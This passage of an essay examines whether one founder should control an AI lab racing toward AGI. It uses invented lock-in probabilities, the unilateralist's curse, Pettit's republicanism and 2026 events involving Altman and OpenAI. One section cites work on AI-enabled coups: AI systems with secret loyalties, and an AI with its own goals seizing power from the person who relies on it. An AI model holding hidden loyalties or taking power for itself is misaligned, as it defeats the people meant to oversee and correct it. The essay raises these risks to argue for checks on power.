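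### The case for a single leader

The best defence of taking control is that it may be necessary. If a dangerous rival is about to reach AGI and only one laboratory can stop it, a founder of that laboratory who declines power out of modesty leaves it to the rival. Most people accept similar reasoning about self-defence, where the law permits force that would otherwise be a crime.

Even if someone must act to keep a rival from controlling AGI, it doesn't follow that one person should be in charge. Defenders of one-person control can answer that a laboratory in a close race has to decide quickly what to build and how much to spend, and that the rival might win while a divided board is still arguing. They can add that a single leader is easier to hold responsible, because committee members can blame one another.

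Both are good reasons to let one person run a laboratory, but they are much weaker reasons to make that person hard to remove. A general can decide alone during a battle even though the government can dismiss him the next morning. People can blame a leader whom nobody can dismiss, but he is not accountable in any useful sense. Self-defence permits only as much force as the threat requires, so by that comparison the danger of a rival justifies only as much control as it takes to stop the rival.

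### When a second laboratory reduces the danger

An invented example shows how demanding that standard is. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of reaching AGI with a decisive lead. In the other 40% of cases, several developers reach AGI at about the same time and nobody gains lasting power. If the rival gets that lead, it has a 20% chance of locking in its power. The risk of lock-in is therefore 60% × 20%, or 12%.

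A founder now starts a second laboratory, which has a 35% chance of winning and cuts the rival's chance to 45%. The rival still contributes 45% × 20%, or 9 percentage points of risk. The total returns to 12% if the new laboratory adds 3 points, so starting it reduces the risk only if its own lock-in rate is below 3/35, or about 8.6%.

| Case | Rival's chance of winning × lock-in rate | Newcomer's chance of winning × lock-in rate | Total risk |
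|---|---|---|---|
| No newcomer | 60% × 20% | None | 12% |
| Newcomer as dangerous as the rival | 45% × 20% | 35% × 20% | 16% |
| Newcomer with shared control | 45% × 20% | 35% × 5% | 10.75% |
| Shared control, but the race makes the rival more dangerous | 45% × 25% | 35% × 5% | 13% |
| Newcomer with a single leader who wins more often | 35% × 20% | 45% × 20% | 16% |

A newcomer that is exactly as dangerous as the rival makes the world less safe, because only 15 of the 35 percentage points in its chance of winning come from the rival's chance. The other 20 come from cases in which nobody would have won.

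Another part of the argument is that the rival would be worse, so suppose that its permanent rule would do twice as much harm and count each of its lock-ins double. The expected harm is then 24 without the newcomer. With a newcomer that has the same 20% lock-in rate, it is 25, with 18 from the rival and 7 from the newcomer. A founder can therefore leave the world slightly worse off by competing, even if they would make a much better dictator than the rival.

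The defence from speed can be tested the same way. In the last row of the table, a single leader raises the newcomer's chance of winning to 45% and cuts the rival's to 35%. Even with this large improvement, the single leader matches the 10.75% risk under shared control only if his own lock-in rate is no higher than about 8.3%. Making the laboratory faster would not be worth it if it also made the leader twice as likely to keep power permanently.

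Nobody knows the real probabilities, and besides the danger of lock-in, a race may cause accidents. But under almost any probabilities, a founder has to make two separate comparisons. Comparing a world with the new laboratory to one without it may show that the founder should compete. To justify sole control, the founder must also compare the laboratory under one person with the same laboratory under several, and fear of the rival does not settle which of those is better.

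### Whether one winner is inevitable

Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Altman told a staff meeting in October 2026 that the race could end in three ways. In the one he reportedly favoured, an international body like the United Nations' nuclear watchdog would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing. In another, the leading laboratories would merge into one organisation similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. In the last, one company would build an AI that could improve itself, and the company would then pull ahead and cut its competitors off from the chips they needed. Altman called this ending "terrible" and said he had included it only for completeness.

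Altman runs a leading laboratory and evidently did not think a single winner was inevitable, though he has an interest in seeming reasonable. People who believe a single winner is inevitable have little reason to work on alternatives, and may help bring about the outcome they fear.

The winner might also fail to control its AI. *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that a small group could use AI to seize power without the soldiers and officials a coup normally needs. Davidson and his co-authors worry about systems that obey one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and a few people having exclusive access to the most capable systems. A reader commenting on the work pointed out that anyone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI to do it, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. An AI with goals of its own could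 then take power for itself much more easily. If that is right, a founder who governs alone with the help of AI increases the danger of losing control of it.

These dangers do not depend on which founder is in charge. The more likely control of AGI is to be permanent, the more urgent it is to stop a rival and the more dangerous it is to trust anyone else with sole control. Founders tend to mention only the urgency of stopping a rival.

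The claim that someone worse will otherwise win is a forecast, and people in a race often get such forecasts wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the case of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but changed his mind when war broke out because the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

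Rotblat's decision may still have been right given what he knew in 1939. But he could correct his mistake only by leaving, and the project continued without him. OpenAI's founders forecast no better than he did. In 2018 Musk gave OpenAI no chance of mattering without a dramatic change, and by the time he sued, it was one of the leading laboratories.

### Why contenders misjudge themselves

If five laboratories each claim to be the safest, at least four of them are wrong. Their leaders may all be sincere, since they know their own good intentions at first hand but see only what their rivals do. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, the critic Gary Marcus imagined a future OpenAI model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. He would not want Altman to decide alone whether to release it, and called for outside review. Marcus was attacking Altman's honesty, but an honest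 leader would need outside review too, because honesty doesn't prevent mistakes.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a related problem, the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people could each start something that affects everyone, and each decides independently whether it would do good. Suppose five people could each launch a harmful project, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67%. For *N* people who each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

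Nobody in this example is selfish, and each person is right four times out of five. The project goes ahead so often because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. If the five took a majority vote instead, the project would go ahead by mistake only if at least three of them were wrong, which has about a 6% chance.

These figures assume that the five err independently. The founders of AI companies know one another and have read many of the same essays, so they may well make the same mistakes. In that case, the chance that at least one goes ahead is lower than 67%, but a majority vote among them also protects the public less.

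The model also assumes that a project's value does not depend on who undertakes it, but founders who want control believe it does. The model therefore applies best to whether anyone should start another laboratory. For sole control, the nearest comparison is the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated the item's value. If several founders estimate how safely they would use AGI and the most confident one takes control, that founder's estimate is probably too high.

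A founder who understands this should demand more evidence before acting. In one model by Bostrom and colleagues, each of four potential actors should go ahead only if they estimate the benefit to be at least one standard deviation above zero. Founders cannot calculate a threshold this precisely, but they can ask why other well-informed people with the same opportunity have not taken it.

Deferring to a vote raises the question of who votes. A vote among people able to build AGI would leave out those who could have tried but thought it a bad idea, so it would favour building. It would also exclude the millions of people the decision affects. An agreement among the heads of AI companies would have both faults.

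The usual objection is that much of history's progress came from people who defied their peers. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves and give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. They accept that following their advice might not have made history go better, but suggest that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* slightly overstates their position when it claims they concede that history counts against their advice.

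Ellsberg's example gives little support to founders who want control. He made public information that a few officials had kept secret, and afterwards anyone could dispute his decision. A founder who takes sole control of AGI would be acting alone to stop others from having a say.

### Power in good hands

The philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom gives a reason to object to one founder controlling AGI, even if that founder really is the safest and would never misuse it. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their lives without having to answer to them, however kindly that power would be used. He calls such power domination. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes all day is still not free, because the master could change his mind.

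The numerical example counts harm only when a winner locks in its power. But if Pettit is right, people who can only hope that the winner won't do so have already lost some freedom. His view also supports the 2017 email's argument that OpenAI's structure mattered more than Musk's intentions.

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a personal post on an OpenAI blog, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning Pettit. Ball wants a balance of power in which "no single actor, or small set of actors, can dominate the rest". He does not want to spread power as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could easily hurt thousands of others would also be out of balance. He applies the same principle to companies, saying that no one company or oligopoly should control the economy.

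The strongest reply to Pettit is that free countries sometimes give a leader extraordinary powers in an emergency, when ordinary procedures would be too slow, and a rival on the verge of permanent rule would be as serious an emergency as any. The Roman republic, from which Pettit takes many of his ideas, appointed a dictator to deal with a particular danger, normally for no more than six months.

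But others appointed the Roman dictator, and he returned his powers to institutions that existed before him and could continue without him. A founder who claims emergency powers over AGI decides that there is an emergency, chooses himself to deal with it and judges when it is over. The emergency might never end, because there will usually be another rival. Even Rome's safeguards eventually failed, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

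So emergencies can justify temporary power that somebody else grants and can take back. The case is harder when nobody has time to grant it. A founder might then be right to act first, but only if he gives other people the power, from the beginning, to judge his actions and remove him. If he waits until the danger has passed to do this, everyone has to rely on his kindness in the meantime, which Pettit thinks is not enough.

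### How power-seeking looks from outside

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) considers how the same behaviour looks to outsiders, who cannot know a founder's motives. He calls a group "structurally power-seeking" if it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its reasons. Examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and keeping research secret. He argues that outsiders see much the same actions from someone who wants to protect the world as from someone who wants to rule it, so they sensibly judge both by how the balance of power changes. Ngo does not say that people in power-seeking groups are selfish or mistaken.

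Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, was writing mainly about people who work on AI safety. He noted that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, but thought the public had mostly already taken this into account.

He warns particularly against believing that it is your job to "ensure" that things go well. Someone who believes this will want to control other people because they might spoil the plan. When those people resist, he becomes more worried and wants more control. The history of the AI companies closely resembles this pattern. Musk's fear of Google led to OpenAI, whose leaders came to fear Musk, and distrust of Altman led to Anthropic. Each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about.

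Ngo recommends work that the public can recognise as legitimate, such as informing people and creating ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also thinks that, over time, decision-makers' competence will matter more and their early concern about AI will matter less. This weakens founders' common claim that they deserve trust because they saw the danger first. A later reader gave the post a score of zero, arguing that legitimacy will not prevent a political fight once AI matters to voters. Even if that is true, a founder who seeks sole control would face more resistance than one who shares it.

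### Altman and the ring of power

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. It bounced off and hurt nobody. Hours later, Altman published a post with a photograph of his husband and their toddler, which he hoped would discourage another attack, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* reports that he also admitted past mistakes and compared the industry's power struggles to the "Ring of Power". In J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring gives its owner power over others and corrupts even those who want to use it for good.

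PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes Altman as writing that this dynamic "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely and wrote that the democratic process must remain "more powerful than companies". The comparison to Tolkien's ring describes the disputes since 2013 well, and Altman deserves credit for not suggesting that the most trustworthy person be given the ring. But the wise characters in the story refuse the ring and have it destroyed, while Altman's company was trying to build AGI as fast as it safely could.

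Others had already used the image against Altman. In an earlier TED interview, Chris Anderson showed him a picture of the ring and said Musk thought it had corrupted him, though Anderson added that the same might be true of Musk. Altman challenged him to name examples. *OpenAI #13*, a blog post about the interview, offered eight, several of which are weak. One is that Altman plays down how much AGI will change people's lives, which may be wrong but hardly proves that power has corrupted him. The best example is that Altman had cited the board's power to fire him as a safeguard, then defeated the board when it used that power. A reader thought the post had left out the most serious example, contract terms that let OpenAI withhold equity from staff who criticised it.

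The main reply to Altman's April post was about democracy. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* agreed with much of it but pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker version of the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for some serious harms if it published safety reports and did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly. Lobbying is part of democracy, as Platformer accepts, and a company can oppose a bad bill in good faith. But someone who wants voters to have more power than companies should expect to lose some fights over legislation, and not use the company's money to win nearly all of them.

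Companies apparently also accuse rivals of wanting to control AGI when competing for ordinary business customers. Around the time of the post, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story rested on "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called this a caricature.

Altman developed his answer over the following months. In *Our principles* (2026), he promised to resist the concentration of power and said that AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. He added that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", without saying who would decide. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggested that the new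 principles might be a response to political pressure and the threat of regulation. That is possible, but in 2015, before there was much pressure of that kind, Altman had already promised to spread power.

A bigger difficulty is that sharing a technology does not mean sharing control of it. Someone with a personal AGI that runs on OpenAI's computers can use it to start a business or understand a contract, but OpenAI still decides what the next model will do, keeps its most capable systems to itself for as long as it likes, and can close the person's account. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026) noted that OpenAI's most powerful models remained closed. Wide access would make people richer and perhaps better able to resist a government or company, but it would not give them a vote in these decisions.

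OpenAI could share much more by publishing its models for anyone to run. Nobody could then take them back, which would protect users from OpenAI but also let malicious people use the models. Ball's worry about individuals who can easily harm thousands is a good reason not to share everything. But withholding anything leaves a few people in charge of what to withhold, and somebody has to be able to check them.

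*All Watched Over* (2026), whose author works on AI safety and wrote it after a discussion with Altman, questions whether concentrating power can lead to sharing it. It criticises the belief that the "good guys must win" and argues that the United States has relied on checks and balances, so it has not needed every president to be a saint. It also warns that revolutions often end in authoritarian rule. Not all do, but a laboratory that plans to share power after it wins should be able to explain what will make it keep to that plan.

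### Promises that others can enforce

Such a laboratory needs a credible commitment, meaning that others can enforce its promise to give up power even if the person who made the promise changes their mind. Ball quotes James Madison, who helped write the US constitution and doubted that "parchment barriers" would be enough to contain people who wanted power. Somebody must have both the right and the means to enforce the rules. OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman in 2023 but not the means to enforce its decision.

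The simplest remedy is to end the leader's special powers on a fixed date, because a leader can argue for years about whether a company has reached AGI but can't dispute the date. AGI might arrive earlier, however, so a careful rule would end the powers on that date or when outside experts find that the company's AI has passed an agreed test, whichever comes first. The voting rule also matters, because a deadlock would end the powers if others had to vote to renew them, but would keep the leader in place if others had to vote to end them.

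Succession rules matter because power could last for generations, and trust in its first holder does not carry over to later ones. If each holder has a 90% chance of using it well, the chance that five in a row do so is only about 59%. The rules should let people the leader did not appoint choose the successor, and should not let control be inherited like ordinary property.

Vetoes protect against rash decisions, but the unilateralist's curse applies to them too. If any of five directors can block a plan, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly objecting to a good one, they will block it 67% of the time. But if each has an 80% chance of spotting a bad plan, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 times. Vetoes therefore suit decisions that nobody could reverse, such as abolishing the rules for removing the leader or handing a powerful model to an army. A majority should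 decide the rest, and no leader should be able to veto his own removal.

Outside oversight helps with mistakes that everyone inside a company shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can replace directors, but its trustees choose their own successors, and it has power over only Anthropic. According to Infobae, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are working on an industry-wide self-regulatory body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they plan to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. Meta and Nvidia object that it would shield the three largest laboratories from smaller competitors. Meta and Nvidia have their own interests, but the objection is fair. It matches the concern about votes that include only the people who build the technology.

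A public body would represent more people than a company would. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could, among other things, slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary. It would have to be strong enough to overrule the companies, so anyone who wanted to control AGI would have a reason to try to take it over. Several overseers with separate sources of power, such as courts, legislatures and independent inspectors, would be slower to act than a single overseer but harder to take over.

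Fines, resignations and the loss of investment may not restrain a leader whose AI can do the work and earn the money. All these remedies therefore have to take effect before the company has AGI, while the leader still depends on other people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose limiting the AI itself, so that it refuses to help anyone seize power, and inspecting it for secret loyalties. These measures could work even if the leader no longer needed staff, provided that he could not retrain the system without someone else's agreement.

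Founders usually object that they cannot accept such limits while their rivals are free of them. At a conference in September 2026, Altman argued that a company's commitment to safety should not depend on what its rivals do, according to *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says* (Constantin, 2026). The invented example suggests that a company need not wait for its rivals before limiting its leader's power either. Suppose shared control slows the newcomer, reducing its chance of winning from 35% to 30% and raising the rival's from 45% to 50%. If the newcomer's lock-in rate is 5%, the total risk is 11.5%. This is higher than the 10.75% with no delay, but lower than the 12% without the newcomer and the 16% if the newcomer is as dangerous as the rival.
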